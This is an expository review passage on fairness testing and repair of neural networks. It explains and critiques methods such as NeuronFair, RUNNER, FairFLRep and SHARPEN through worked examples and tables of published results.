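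Within that layer, the threshold for a biased neuron is the point where the curve meets the line y = x, so the share of neurons with values above the threshold equals the threshold. In the invented layer, the threshold is 0.4, because 40 percent of the neurons have values above 0.4. Neurons D and E therefore count as biased, while C's value is slightly too low.

The rule adapts to each layer without tuning, but it labels more neurons as biased when the differences are larger overall. If half of a layer's neurons were above a threshold of 0.5, the average could be at most 0.75, with half of the values at 1 and the other half at 0.5. So unless the curve drops abruptly through the line, the rule must label at least half of the neurons as biased in a layer with an AUC of 0.7513, and it cannot single out a handful of them.

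The measure also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without affecting the network's decisions. Suppose someone doubles all the weights and constants feeding into the invented layer and halves all the weights leading out of it. With ReLU units, which Zheng and colleagues used, every output of the network stays the same. But the activation differences double, the AUC rises from 0.44 to 0.61, and the curve meets the line at 0.6, so C counts as a third biased neuron. The same rescaling could change which layer has the highest AUC.

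A neuron with a large activation difference may also have little influence on the decision, because the next layer gives it a weight near zero or other neurons cancel its effect. Most of the pairs in the average are probably not discriminatory, since Zheng and colleagues found discrimination by gender in only 2.88 percent of randomly sampled inputs to the Adult network. A neuron can therefore count as biased because it carries information about gender, even if that information seldom changes a prediction.

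DeepFAIT, a tool for face classifiers, uses a criterion more closely tied to the classifier's decisions. In *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) compute the same kind of activation differences but divide the pairs into those where the predicted class changes and those where it doesn't. They then use the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks, to determine whether a neuron's differences tend to be larger in one group than in the other. A neuron whose activation differences are equally large in both groups would not qualify, although it could easily count as biased in NeuronFair.

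### Searching from a hidden layer

NeuronFair keeps the global and local phases of the earlier tools, and again takes its seeds in turn from four clusters of training records. The main change is the function whose gradient it follows. For one input x and its partner x′, this function is

J(x) = −Σ_k s_k · f_k(x′) · log f_k(x)

The sum runs over the neurons of the most biased layer. The switch s_k is 1 if neuron k is biased or is in a small random selection, and 0 otherwise. The formula is adapted from the cross-entropy loss, with activations in place of probabilities. Zheng and colleagues call it a dynamic loss because the random selection changes during the search.

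The search is meant to increase the activation differences of the biased neurons, but a higher J does not always mean a larger difference. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 for x and 0.2 for x′, its term in J is −0.2 × ln 0.5 = 0.14. Lowering the activation for x to 0.2 removes the difference but raises the term to 0.32.

NeuronFair avoids this problem by also computing the gradient at x′, with the roles reversed, and adding the two gradients. In this example, with the other input's activation held fixed each time, the neuron's gradient has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at x and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 at x′. The combined step therefore mainly lowers the smaller activation, which widens the gap if the two activations respond differently to the step. If they respond identically, as in a linear model, the gap stays the same, and NeuronFair has the same limitation as ADF. The logarithm is also undefined for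 an activation of zero, which ReLU neurons often have, so a program must handle that case separately.

The random selection covers 5 percent of the layer. Zheng and colleagues say it makes the instances more diverse because it adds different neurons to the loss at different times. The second hidden layer of the Adult network has 32 neurons, so the selection picks only one or two. The biased neurons already make up most of that layer, so the random draw will often leave the loss unchanged. It can make more difference in the networks for COMPAS and for the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US dataset on the use of medical care, because some of their layers have 256 neurons.

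As in EIDIG, each gradient goes into a running record with momentum:

m ← 0.1·m + ∇J(x)

m′ ← 0.1·m′ + ∇J(x′)

In the global phase, NeuronFair then moves every non-protected feature a by one unit in the direction sign(m_a + m′_a). Unlike ADF and EIDIG, it moves a feature even if the two gradients have opposite signs, using the sign of the one larger in magnitude, so it usually changes more features in each round.

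Momentum probably contributes little to NeuronFair's advantage in speed and number of instances, although Zheng and colleagues name it as one of the reasons. With a factor of 0.1, earlier gradients of a given size together add at most a ninth of that size to the accumulated gradient. EIDIG already used stronger momentum, with a factor of 0.5.

The local phase uses a factor of 0.05 and favours features with small gradients, as ADF does, but NeuronFair passes the reciprocals 1/|m_a + m′_a| through the softmax function, which exaggerates differences between large numbers. For two features with summed gradients of 0.1 and 0.5, the reciprocals are 10 and 2. ADF's formula would give the first feature an 83 percent probability of being chosen, but softmax gives it more than 99.9 percent. NeuronFair then makes a separate random draw for each feature, so a single step can change several features or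 none. It moves the selected features in the direction of the gradient, whereas ADF chooses the direction at random.

### Why a hidden layer may help with vanishing gradients

A gradient at the input is a product of rates of change, one for each layer it passes through. If every layer halves it, six layers reduce it to a sixty-fourth of its size. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which is familiar from training deep networks. A backward pass that starts from the second hidden layer goes through two layers of weights instead of six, which shortens the product and the computation.

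Smaller gradients alone would hardly affect the older tools. In the global phase, ADF and EIDIG use only the sign of each gradient, which is the same for 0.4 and 0.0004. In the local phase, they divide by the sum over all features, so a common factor cancels out. But if the gradient is exactly zero, ADF has no direction to move in.

Gradients can easily vanish in the networks that Zheng and colleagues tested. The Adult network narrows from 64 neurons in the first hidden layer to 32, 16, 8 and then 4. If all four ReLU neurons in the last hidden layer output zero, small changes to the input don't affect the prediction, so every input gradient is zero. The gradients are also zero when the predicted probability is so close to 100 percent that the computer rounds it to 100. A search that starts from the second hidden layer avoids both problems. This is a good reason to expect an advantage over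 ADF and EIDIG, but Zheng and colleagues did not count how often gradients vanished for those two methods.

The drawback of this shortcut is that NeuronFair's loss contains no information about which side of the decision boundary an input is on. The search relies on large differences in one hidden layer leading to different decisions, which it can confirm only by checking each new pair.

### Results on tabular data

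Zheng and colleagues compared the tools on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each cell in the table gives the results for ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair, in that order. For the global phase, they counted discriminatory instances among 1,000 distinct inputs, or among 600 for German Credit. For the local phase, they gave every tool the same starting instances and counted how many of 1,000 distinct inputs around each were discriminatory.

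| Dataset and protected attribute | Discriminatory instances, full search | Global phase | Local phase, per starting instance | Seconds per 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 33,365 / 57,386 / 122,370 | 261 / 404 / 864 | 128 / 142 / 143 | 298 / 156 / 122 |
| Adult, race | 57,716 / 88,650 / 172,995 | 332 / 459 / 959 | 174 / 193 / 189 | 268 / 146 / 114 |
| Adult, age | 188,057 / 251,156 / 358,201 | 538 / 695 / 974 | 350 / 361 / 367 | 214 / 119 / 106 |
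| German Credit, gender | 57,386 / 64,075 / 68,218 | 541 / 577 / 599 | 106 / 111 / 113 | 488 / 344 / 296 |
| German Credit, age | 236,551 / 239,107 / 255,971 | 598 / 599 / 600 | 396 / 400 / 426 | 209 / 116 / 104 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 167,361 / 197,341 / 302,821 | 678 / 697 / 999 | 247 / 283 / 303 | 473 / 247 / 117 |
| COMPAS, race | 12,335 / 13,451 / 11,232 | 745 / 749 / 930 | 17 / 18 / 12 | 254 / 200 / 188 |
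| MEPS, gender | 77,794 / 101,132 / 130,898 | 650 / 692 / 1,000 | 120 / 146 / 149 | 218 / 182 / 152 |

On the Adult dataset with gender as the protected attribute, NeuronFair found more than twice as many discriminatory instances as EIDIG and almost four times as many as ADF. Nearly all of its lead over EIDIG comes from the global phase, where it found 864 starting points and EIDIG found 404. In the local phase, NeuronFair found an average of 143 instances per starting point, compared with 142 for EIDIG. Multiplying the two numbers for each tool gives 123,552 and 57,368, close to the actual totals. Averaged over all eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, NeuronFair's local phase found only 2.9 percent more instances than EIDIG's.

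NeuronFair and EIDIG also had similar success rates on Adult with gender, at 28.19 and 27.24 percent, while ADF's was 16.42 percent. NeuronFair's lead was larger elsewhere. On German Credit with gender, its success rate was 36.57 percent against 17.23 percent for EIDIG. EIDIG generated about twice as many distinct inputs, so the total numbers of discriminatory inputs they found differed by only 6 percent.

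The paper reports that NeuronFair found an average of 5.84 times as many instances as four other tools, with an average speed-up of 534.56 percent. Two of those tools, Aequitas and Symbolic Generation, do far worse than the others, which raises both averages. Compared with EIDIG alone, NeuronFair found 1.4 times as many instances in total and needed 21 percent less time per 1,000 instances. Compared with ADF, it found 1.7 times as many and took about half as long.

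In the same results, EIDIG found 22 percent more instances than ADF in total. This is close to its original lead, which had almost disappeared in the *MAFT* experiments, so the advantage evidently varies from one set of models to another.

Only on COMPAS did NeuronFair find fewer instances in total than EIDIG. Zheng and colleagues used a version of the dataset with 400 columns, one for each possible value of an attribute, each containing a 0 or a 1. They suspect that this sparse coding makes the gradients from biased neurons less efficient. But NeuronFair still led in the global phase, with 930 instances against EIDIG's 749. It fell behind only in the local phase, where it found 12 instances around each starting point against EIDIG's 18. The rules of the local phase are therefore a more likely cause. For example, when a column can only be 0 or 1, always moving it in the direction of the gradient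 allows at most one change, while ADF's random direction can also reverse an earlier change.

It is also hard to tell how much of NeuronFair's lead is due to the biased neurons. NeuronFair differs from EIDIG in the loss, the layer where the gradient starts, the rule for disagreeing signs, the momentum and the choice of features in the local phase. Zheng and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time. As a simple control, they could have run the same search with randomly chosen neurons or with the whole layer.

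The number of rounds could also matter. NeuronFair ran up to 40 rounds per seed in the global phase. The paper states both that all methods used the same settings and that each older tool ran with the best settings from its own paper, which for ADF would mean ten rounds. With 40 rounds, a search has more chances to land in a discriminatory region. It can also move a record far from the person it started with, since most coded attributes have fewer than 40 values.

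### How localised the biased neurons are

To explain why NeuronFair works better, Zheng and colleagues examined which biased neurons each method's generated inputs activate. In the second hidden layer of the Adult network, with gender as the protected attribute, NeuronFair's discriminatory instances activated all 24 biased neurons, while EIDIG's activated 18 and ADF's 15.

That layer has 32 neurons, so 75 percent of them count as biased. Most of the layer reacts when gender changes, as one would expect of a fully connected layer in which every neuron receives information from every input feature. The result therefore doesn't trace discrimination to a small group of neurons. Restricting the loss to 24 of the 32 neurons also differs little from using the whole layer.

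NeuronFair sometimes labels fewer neurons as biased. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a curve that meets the line at 0.33, where 32.81 percent of the neurons are above the threshold. That is 21 of 64 neurons, which fits the width of the first hidden layer. But this layer is less biased by their own measure, and the search does not start from it.

DeepFAIT's stricter criterion also selects most neurons. In the five deepest layers of a face recognition network, between 65 and 100 percent of the neurons passed its test for race or gender. With a large dataset, a statistical test can detect very small differences, so a neuron can pass even when the difference is very small. The size of the test statistic is more informative. Most neurons had low values and a few had very high ones, up to 9,309 for race, where about 4 is enough to pass. This spread is better evidence that some neurons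 are much more closely associated with changed decisions than others, though it doesn't show that they cause the changes.

### What the coverage result shows

The comparison of 24, 18 and 15 neurons uses neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced as a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. It is usually the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Zheng and colleagues normalised the activations, used a threshold of 0.5 and considered only the biased neurons.

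NeuronFair would probably do well on this measure even if the neurons had nothing to do with discrimination, because its loss is built from the activations of the same 24 neurons, which ADF and EIDIG don't use. A comparison with neurons that none of the searches used, or a test of whether activating the 24 neurons changes decisions, would be more informative.

The sample sizes also favour NeuronFair. Zheng and colleagues drew 10 percent of each tool's instances, which would be about 12,200 for NeuronFair, 5,700 for EIDIG and 3,300 for ADF. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage with a fixed threshold can only stay the same or rise when a tester adds inputs. If the count pools all the inputs in a sample, as neuron coverage normally does, the tool with the most instances has an advantage that equal samples would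 have removed.

Coverage also depends on how high a neuron's activation is, whereas a biased neuron is defined by how much its activation changes when gender changes. Coverage therefore includes a neuron with a normalised activation of 0.9 for both the man and the woman, but leaves out one that drops from 0.4 to 0 when gender changes.

As a control, Zheng and colleagues also sampled non-discriminatory inputs from each search, and these activated none of the 24 neurons. If these inputs are otherwise similar to the discriminatory ones, this would be strong evidence of a link between the neurons and discrimination.

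But the finding is difficult to reconcile with how NeuronFair selects the neurons. With 75 percent of the layer above the threshold, the threshold must be about 0.75 after tanh, which corresponds to an average activation difference of almost 1. ReLU activations are never negative, so the larger of each selected neuron's two activations must average almost 1 or more across ordinary pairs, most of which are probably not discriminatory. Whether an activation of 1 counts as high or low depends on the normalisation, which the paper doesn't specify.

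Two studies of neuron coverage give further reason to be cautious about treating higher coverage as an explanation for finding more faults, though neither tested for discrimination. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that sets of tests revealed, and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven measures on transformer language models, the type of network behind current chatbots. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new.

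### AUC as a measure of discrimination

Zheng and colleagues also propose using the AUC of the most biased layer to measure how much a whole network discriminates. It is attractive because it requires only a set of ordinary pairs and their activations. They checked it against the share of discriminatory instances in random samples, the quantity that Themis estimates.

They used both measures to rank the original network and five copies retrained on instances from the five tools. They did this for gender, race and age on Adult, and for gender and age on German Credit. The two measures produced the same order in every case, a rank correlation of 1.00.

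Six unrelated values would match a given order only one time in 720, so this is not a coincidence. But the original network is far ahead of the others on both measures, and the retrained ones are very close together. On German Credit with gender, the sampled shares for two of them are 0.55 and 0.56 percent. It would take about a million random inputs per network for the standard error to be as small as this gap. Even if the AUC were an excellent measure, one would not expect it to put such close values in exactly the same order.

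The two measures also disagree across different networks and attributes in the same results. The original Adult network has an AUC of 0.7513 for gender, and 2.88 percent of random inputs are discriminatory. After retraining on instances from Aequitas, the network has an AUC of only 0.1565 for age, but 4.40 percent of random inputs are discriminatory. Judged by AUC, the first case is almost five times as bad, even though the second has a larger share of discriminatory inputs. A low AUC may indicate that retraining has reduced discrimination in one network, but it does not measure how often that network discriminates.

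Zheng and colleagues also describe the AUC as 8.46 times more "significant" than the sampled share. This figure compares the two measures' standard deviations across the six versions. The AUC varies more because its values run from about 0.09 to 0.86, while most of the sampled shares are below 0.05. A larger spread doesn't make a measure more accurate, and multiplying the sampled share by ten would reverse the comparison.

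The DeepFAIT experiments provide somewhat broader evidence. Zhang and colleagues made 40 altered copies of one face recognition network, for example by adding noise to its weights or shuffling them. They then measured the spread of selected neurons' activation differences, using only non-discriminatory pairs. The spread was smaller in fairer copies, with correlations of −0.69 and −0.90 for two versions of the measure. This supports a connection between activation differences and discrimination across more than six models, although all 40 came from the same original.

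### Whether the neurons cause the discrimination

Setting the activations of these neurons to zero directly tests whether they cause discrimination. Zheng and colleagues report in their introduction that discrimination falls when they do this, and conclude that the neurons cause it. The paper doesn't report how far discrimination fell, which network they tested, or what happened to accuracy.

Those details matter a great deal when the neurons make up 24 of a layer's 32. If they are set to zero, only eight neurons still pass information to the rest of the network, and its predictions may become nearly constant. A network that makes the same prediction for everyone has no discriminatory instances, but it is useless. Removing 24 randomly chosen neurons could therefore reduce discrimination too. To show that the biased neurons have a special role, researchers would have to show that removing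 them reduces discrimination more than removing other groups of the same size, at a similar accuracy.

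## Locating units by their effect on the output, from 2022

NeuronFair selects neurons by activation difference, without accounting for the weights that follow. In a small invented example, a network's last hidden layer has four neurons, and two applicants differ only in gender. The network multiplies each activation by the neuron's outgoing weight, adds the products, subtracts 3.5 and approves the application if the result is positive.

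| Neuron | Activation, man | Activation, woman | Activation difference | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | +2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +6 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |

The man's score is 1.5 and the woman's is −0.5, so the network approves him and rejects her. A ranks first by activation difference and B ranks last. But A has an outgoing weight of zero, so it cannot affect any decision. B's small change is multiplied by 5 and accounts for the whole gap of 2 points. C and D each have a large effect, but the two effects cancel.

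Several methods since 2022 have tried to rank neurons by their effect on the output. Any such method should discard neuron A. Neurons C and D are harder to rank because each has a large effect on its own, but together they contribute nothing to the gap.

### Overriding a neuron

The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to fix its activation at some value β, whatever the input, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. Causal analysis writes this intervention as do(v = β). The effect of neuron v on an outcome y is the way the expected outcome,

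E[y | do(v = β)],

changes with β. If y measures unfairness and stays the same for every β, the neuron isn't responsible for it.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) introduced CARE, which uses causal analysis to choose the neurons and then searches for better weights for them. Li, Cao and colleagues, in *RUNNER*, describe its target as individual discrimination. The search uses particle swarm optimisation. Each "particle" x is one candidate set of new weights, and it moves according to

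v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here v is the particle's velocity, p is the best set of weights this particle has found, and g is the best set any particle has found. ω, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The search needs no gradient, so it can directly minimise a quantity such as the number of changed decisions. The weights that CARE didn't select stay the same.

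Locating neurons this way can take a long time. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, timed CARE on networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give the answer an attacker chose. On VGG16, a large image classifier, CARE took 34,324 seconds to locate the neurons, while their own tool, SHARPEN, took 12. On the related VGG13 network, with much smaller images, CARE took 43 seconds and SHARPEN took 8.

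IDNN, from *Isolation-Based Debugging for Neural Networks* (2024), uses the override itself as the repair. It freezes the outputs of the neurons it holds responsible and leaves the weights alone. A frozen neuron contributes the same amount to both scores, so it can no longer pass on any information about gender. In the invented network, freezing neurons halfway between their two activations has these results:

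| Frozen neuron | Score, man | Score, woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | −1.5 | 2.5 | −4 |
| D | 4.5 | −3.5 | 8 |
| C and D | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Freezing B ends the discrimination. Freezing C reverses it, so that the network now rejects the man, and freezing D quadruples the gap. Freezing one neuron at a time would therefore make C and D seem more influential than B, even though freezing C and D together has no effect.

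The frozen value also matters. Fixing B's output at 0 instead of 0.8 lowers both scores to −3.5, so the network rejects both applicants. The pair is no longer discriminatory, but the network is also stricter with everyone else.

### From decision paths to the gap between groups

*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) looks for paths through the network, rather than single neurons, on which the network bases its prediction on a protected attribute. According to Li and colleagues, it first runs all the training records through the network to learn each neuron's average behaviour. A forward analysis of individual records then picks out neurons that behave unfairly, and a backward analysis from the output keeps the neurons and connections that contributed most to the decision.

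To repair the network, FairNeuron groups the records that trigger these paths and retrains the network on them with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. This is meant to make the network rely on all the features. Li and colleagues object that the training loss stays the same, so the retraining may leave the unfair neurons unchanged, and that dropout may switch off the neurons that need correcting.

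Their own method, RUNNER, which they presented in April 2024, replaces the path analysis with a single formula. It starts from a group measure, the gap between two groups' average outputs:

Gap_DP = |E₀[f(x)] − E₁[f(x)]|

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the two groups, and f(x) is the network's output before it becomes a yes-or-no decision. Unlike a count of decisions, this gap has a useful gradient. A second version, for equalized odds, computes the gap separately for people whose correct label is positive and people whose correct label is negative, then adds the two gaps.

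The unfairness importance of neuron m is the squared change in the gap when the neuron's parameters w_m are set to zero:

UI_m = (Gap(W) − Gap(W with w_m = 0))²

Computing this exactly would mean removing every neuron in turn. RUNNER instead uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the current slope of the gap in a straight line:

UI_m ≈ (∂Gap/∂w_m · w_m)²

One backward pass provides the slopes for all neurons at once.

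Suppose the man and the woman in the example are the only members of their groups, and f is the raw score. The approximation then gives the squares of the contributions in the first table: 0 for A, 4 for B, and 36 for both C and D. A correctly drops out, but D ties with C for the top rank even though it narrows the gap, which would grow from 2 to 8 without it. Squaring hides whether a neuron widens or narrows the gap. The step-by-step algorithm that Li and colleagues print omits the square, so it would pick C first, then B, and rank D last. The formula and the algorithm can therefore select different neurons, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

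RUNNER then retrains the whole network with an extra penalty on each selected neuron, equal to the difference between the neuron's average activations in the two groups. After every update, it recomputes the importance scores and selects neurons again. This repetition helps with cases like C and D. If the first rounds shrink the activation differences of these two neurons towards zero, B has the largest remaining contribution and is repaired next.

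Li and colleagues tested RUNNER on four tabular datasets with gender or race as the protected attribute, using a small feed-forward network with a hidden size of 200. One dataset, LSAC, contains law students' records and is used to predict who will pass the bar exam. In the table, ΔDP is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, and ΔEO is the sum of the differences in their true positive and false positive rates. Each cell gives the results for the original network, FairNeuron and RUNNER, in that order.

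| Dataset | ΔDP | Accuracy when repairing ΔDP | ΔEO | Accuracy when repairing ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.170 / 0.171 / 0.048 | 85.0 / 85.7 / 83.8% | 0.096 / 0.138 / 0.082 | 85.0 / 85.7 / 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 0.174 / 0.190 / 0.006 | 65.5 / 65.8 / 64.9% | 0.348 / 0.353 / 0.046 | 65.3 / 65.8 / 65.1% |
| Credit | 0.134 / 0.156 / 0.056 | 68.2 / 71.1 / 65.4% | 0.343 / 0.442 / 0.179 | 65.0 / 72.1 / 66.0% |
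| LSAC | 0.007 / 0.005 / 0.004 | 83.9 / 85.5 / 84.0% | 0.024 / 0.037 / 0.018 | 84.1 / 85.5 / 67.1% |

RUNNER reduced the gap in all eight cases, and on COMPAS it nearly closed it while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. It failed in practice on LSAC, shown in the last row. The gap there was already tiny and fell only from 0.024 to 0.018, a change smaller than the variation between runs, while accuracy dropped by 17 points.

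FairNeuron was slightly more accurate than the original network in all eight cases but had a larger gap in seven of them. It also took roughly twelve times as long as RUNNER, with most of that time spent on the path analysis. Li and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own method, and they note that it depends heavily on two settings that the user must search for. Their results are still evidence against path selection as a way to achieve group fairness.

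### Comparing groups weight by weight

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) builds on a general repair tool called Arachne and scores individual weights instead of whole neurons. It searches only the last layer's weights, which keeps the search small. Like Arachne, it computes two quantities for each weight. The "gradient loss" is the rate at which the network's error changes with the weight. The "forward impact" measures how much the weight influences the output. To compute it, FairFLRep multiplies the weight by the average activation it receives, adds the output neuron's constant, divides by the total arriving at that neuron, and multiplies this share by the neuron's own effect on the result.

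Neither quantity by itself has anything to do with fairness. Openja and colleagues therefore compute both separately for the group that the model treats worse, which they call deprived, and for the favoured group. When the model predicts the protected attribute itself, for example gender from a photograph, the score of a weight is

score = W_neg · g(wrong, deprived) / (1 + g(wrong, favoured)) − W_pos · g(right, deprived) / (1 + g(right, favoured))

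where g is either the gradient loss or the forward impact, calculated on records that the model classified wrongly or rightly. The formula favours weights that play a part in mistakes about the deprived group but not in correct decisions about it. When the predicted label and the protected attribute are different, as with income and gender, a similar formula separates the two classes instead of right and wrong answers.

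The factors W_neg and W_pos are calculated in several steps from expected and observed frequencies, but they simplify to ratios of rates. W_neg is the deprived group's error rate divided by the favoured group's, and W_pos is the favoured group's accuracy divided by the deprived group's. In an example from the paper, the model misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so W_neg = 0.6/0.2 = 3 and W_pos = 0.8/0.4 = 2.

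The 1 in each denominator prevents division by zero, but it can also nearly cancel the comparison between groups. Suppose a weight has a gradient loss of 0.02 on misclassified women and 0.05 on misclassified men. The fraction is 0.02/1.05 = 0.019. If the gradient loss on misclassified men were zero, the fraction would be 0.020, almost the same. The favoured group affects the ranking only where its gradient loss is not small compared with 1.

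FairFLRep keeps the weights on the Pareto front, which are those that no other weight beats on both gradient loss and forward impact. If three weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), the first two are on the front, but the third is not because the second beats it on both scores. Particle swarm optimisation then searches for new values for the selected weights that minimise a group measure the user chooses, such as the difference in favourable rates or in true positive rates. This objective doesn't include accuracy, which Openja and colleagues measured only afterwards.

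### Shapley values

When neurons interact, the effect of one depends on the others' activations. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for this. The calculation starts with every neuron at a reference activation and switches the neurons one by one to their actual activations. A neuron's Shapley value is the change in the output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

If the output rises by 4 only once two particular neurons have both switched, whichever switches second gets the whole 4, so each gets 2 when averaged over the possible orders. In the four-neuron example, the order makes no difference because the score is a sum. With the woman's activations as the reference, the neurons' values are 0, 2, 6 and −6, which add up to the gap of 2.

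With 20 neurons there are more than two quintillion orders, so exact computation is out of the question for most networks. SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, an approximation that passes contributions backwards through the layers in a single pass. It does this for two networks, a faulty one and a clean one, and the score of neuron j is the difference between its values in the two:

C(j) = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|

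A layer's score is the average of this difference over its units. SHARPEN first picks the layers with the highest scores and then the top K neurons in each.

The comparison makes sense for a backdoor, where the clean network is the one from before the attack, but an unfair network usually has no earlier fair version. Sun and colleagues say they use discriminatory samples as the faulty inputs in fairness repair, but they don't say what they use as the clean network. So it isn't clear what the ranking in their fairness experiments measures.

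SHARPEN repairs the network with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which draws candidate changes from a normal distribution and reshapes the distribution toward those that do well. Because CMA-ES learns which weights should change together, it suits pairs like C and D, where changing one weight alone can do harm.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two feed-forward networks, one with six layers for the census data and one with four for German Credit. They write that their focus is individual fairness, but they define unfairness with a group measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for one group and those for another. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It would be zero for the lender in the opening section that applied opposite rules to green and purple applicants.

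Percentage reductions in this divergence also look larger than the reductions in the gap between groups, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. For gender on the census data, the original network had a divergence of 0.042, about what results if one group gets the favourable prediction 30 percent of the time and the other 18 percent. SHARPEN reduced the divergence by 57 percent, which would correspond to rates of 30 and 22 percent, so the gap would shrink by only a third.

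On average over five combinations of dataset and attribute, SHARPEN cut the divergence by 78.05 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.84 percent. IDNN cut the divergence by 68.36 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.97 percent, though it did better than SHARPEN on gender in the census data, with a reduction of 72 percent. The other three methods had average reductions of 15 to 44 percent. They were CARE, PRDNN (a repair method based on linear programming), and retraining on ADF's discriminatory instances. CARE was designed for individual discrimination, which this test doesn't measure.

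Sun and colleagues rank the methods by a score that adds the percentage reduction in unfairness to the percentage change in accuracy. This strongly favors reducing unfairness. A model that predicts an income below $50,000 for everybody has no divergence and is right for about three-quarters of the census records, so it would score about 86, ahead of SHARPEN's 56.86 for gender and 77.64 for age. The separate figures for unfairness and accuracy are a better guide than the combined score, and SHARPEN still does well on them.

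### Does it matter which neurons a repair changes?

A repair can succeed even if it changes the wrong neurons, because a search over enough weights may find a fairer network from almost any starting selection. These repairs therefore need the same control as NeuronFair, a run with randomly chosen neurons. Among the experiments on RUNNER, FairFLRep and SHARPEN, only those on SHARPEN include this control.

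Sun and colleagues ran their repair on the top-ranked neurons, on randomly chosen ones and on the lowest-ranked ones. The table lists how much each repair changed the fault it was meant to remove. The second task concerns adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method.

| Task | Top-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | −99.12% | −0.51% | −0.05% |
| Adversarial examples, VGG13 | −95.00% | −0.48% | −0.66% |
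| Unfairness by race, census data | −90.80% | −36.36% | −16.67% |

For the two security faults, the result depends entirely on which neurons are chosen. For unfairness, the top-ranked neurons also gave the largest improvement by a wide margin, but the random ones gave 40 percent as much with a smaller loss of accuracy (1.54 percent against 2.37). The lowest-ranked neurons gave the smallest improvement and the largest accuracy loss, 3.05 percent.

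This difference between the tasks is plausible. An attacker adds a backdoor to a finished network as a separate piece of behaviour, and only some neurons may carry it. Race or features related to it can influence the predictions by many routes, and a search can bring two groups' average scores closer together by making changes in any of several layers. The result therefore supports the view that some neurons are better places to reduce unfairness than others, but not that the unfairness is confined to those neurons.

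The comparison also covers only one fairness task. Sun and colleagues report no spread over repeated random draws, and they don't say whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. If they came from anywhere in the network, part of SHARPEN's advantage may come from choosing the right layer. Sun and colleagues also don't give K for the fairness networks. The best value on VGG13 was 20, but the six-layer network that Zheng and colleagues used for the same data has only 16, 8 and 4 neurons in its last three hidden layers, so a K of 20 could select whole layers there.

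Sun and colleagues also kept the selected neurons and replaced CMA-ES with another search method, RACOS. The average reduction in unfairness rose from 78 to 87 percent, and the loss of accuracy from 1.84 to 3.02 percent. They take this as a sign that the results depend mostly on which neurons are selected, since both searches succeed with the same ones. But for gender on the census data, the reduction rose from 57 to 97 percent when only the search changed. That 40-point difference is not far below the 54-point difference between top-ranked and random neurons for race. Random neurons might also do better with RACOS, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

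The FairFLRep experiments are much larger and compare three ways of locating weights, but they have no random baseline. Openja and colleagues kept their own repair step and changed only the localisation method. One variant uses Arachne's original method, and the other uses MOON, a test-selection tool that ranks neurons by how closely their activity is associated with wrong answers. The networks were VGG16 and the small LeNet-5 for photographs of faces, and a convolutional network for tabular data. Each method ran 30 times per case, and a case counted as a tie if the difference in the group measure was negligible or not statistically significant.

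| Data and protected attribute | Cases | Against Arachne's localisation (wins / ties / losses) | Against MOON's localisation (wins / ties / losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, predicting gender; gender protected | 32 | 7 / 23 / 2 | 21 / 7 / 4 |
| Faces, predicting gender; race or age protected | 24 | 11 / 11 / 2 | 15 / 5 / 4 |
| Tables; gender or race protected | 28 | 18 / 9 / 1 | 17 / 9 / 2 |

These counts come from the individual results in the paper, because two of its printed totals leave out some cases. Over all 84 cases, FairFLRep's localisation, which uses a fairness-aware score, beat Arachne's simpler method in 36, lost in 5 and made no difference in 43. Its advantage was clearest on tabular data.

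Openja and colleagues gave Arachne's localisation only misclassified records from the deprived group, so it already focused on the people the model treats worse. The comparison therefore tests the scoring formula more than the general idea of accounting for fairness. The three methods may also select different numbers of weights, because the size of a Pareto front depends on the data, while MOON's variant takes the top 15 percent of neurons. A method could perform better just because it gives the search more weights to adjust.

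The objective of the repair seems to matter more than the localisation. Unmodified Arachne is designed to correct misclassifications, not to improve group fairness. FairFLRep beat this version in 78 of the 84 cases, tied in three and lost in three. When Arachne was given a fairness objective but kept its own localisation, half of all cases were ties. The fairness objective tended to lower accuracy, which was below that of unmodified Arachne in 46 cases and above it in 20.

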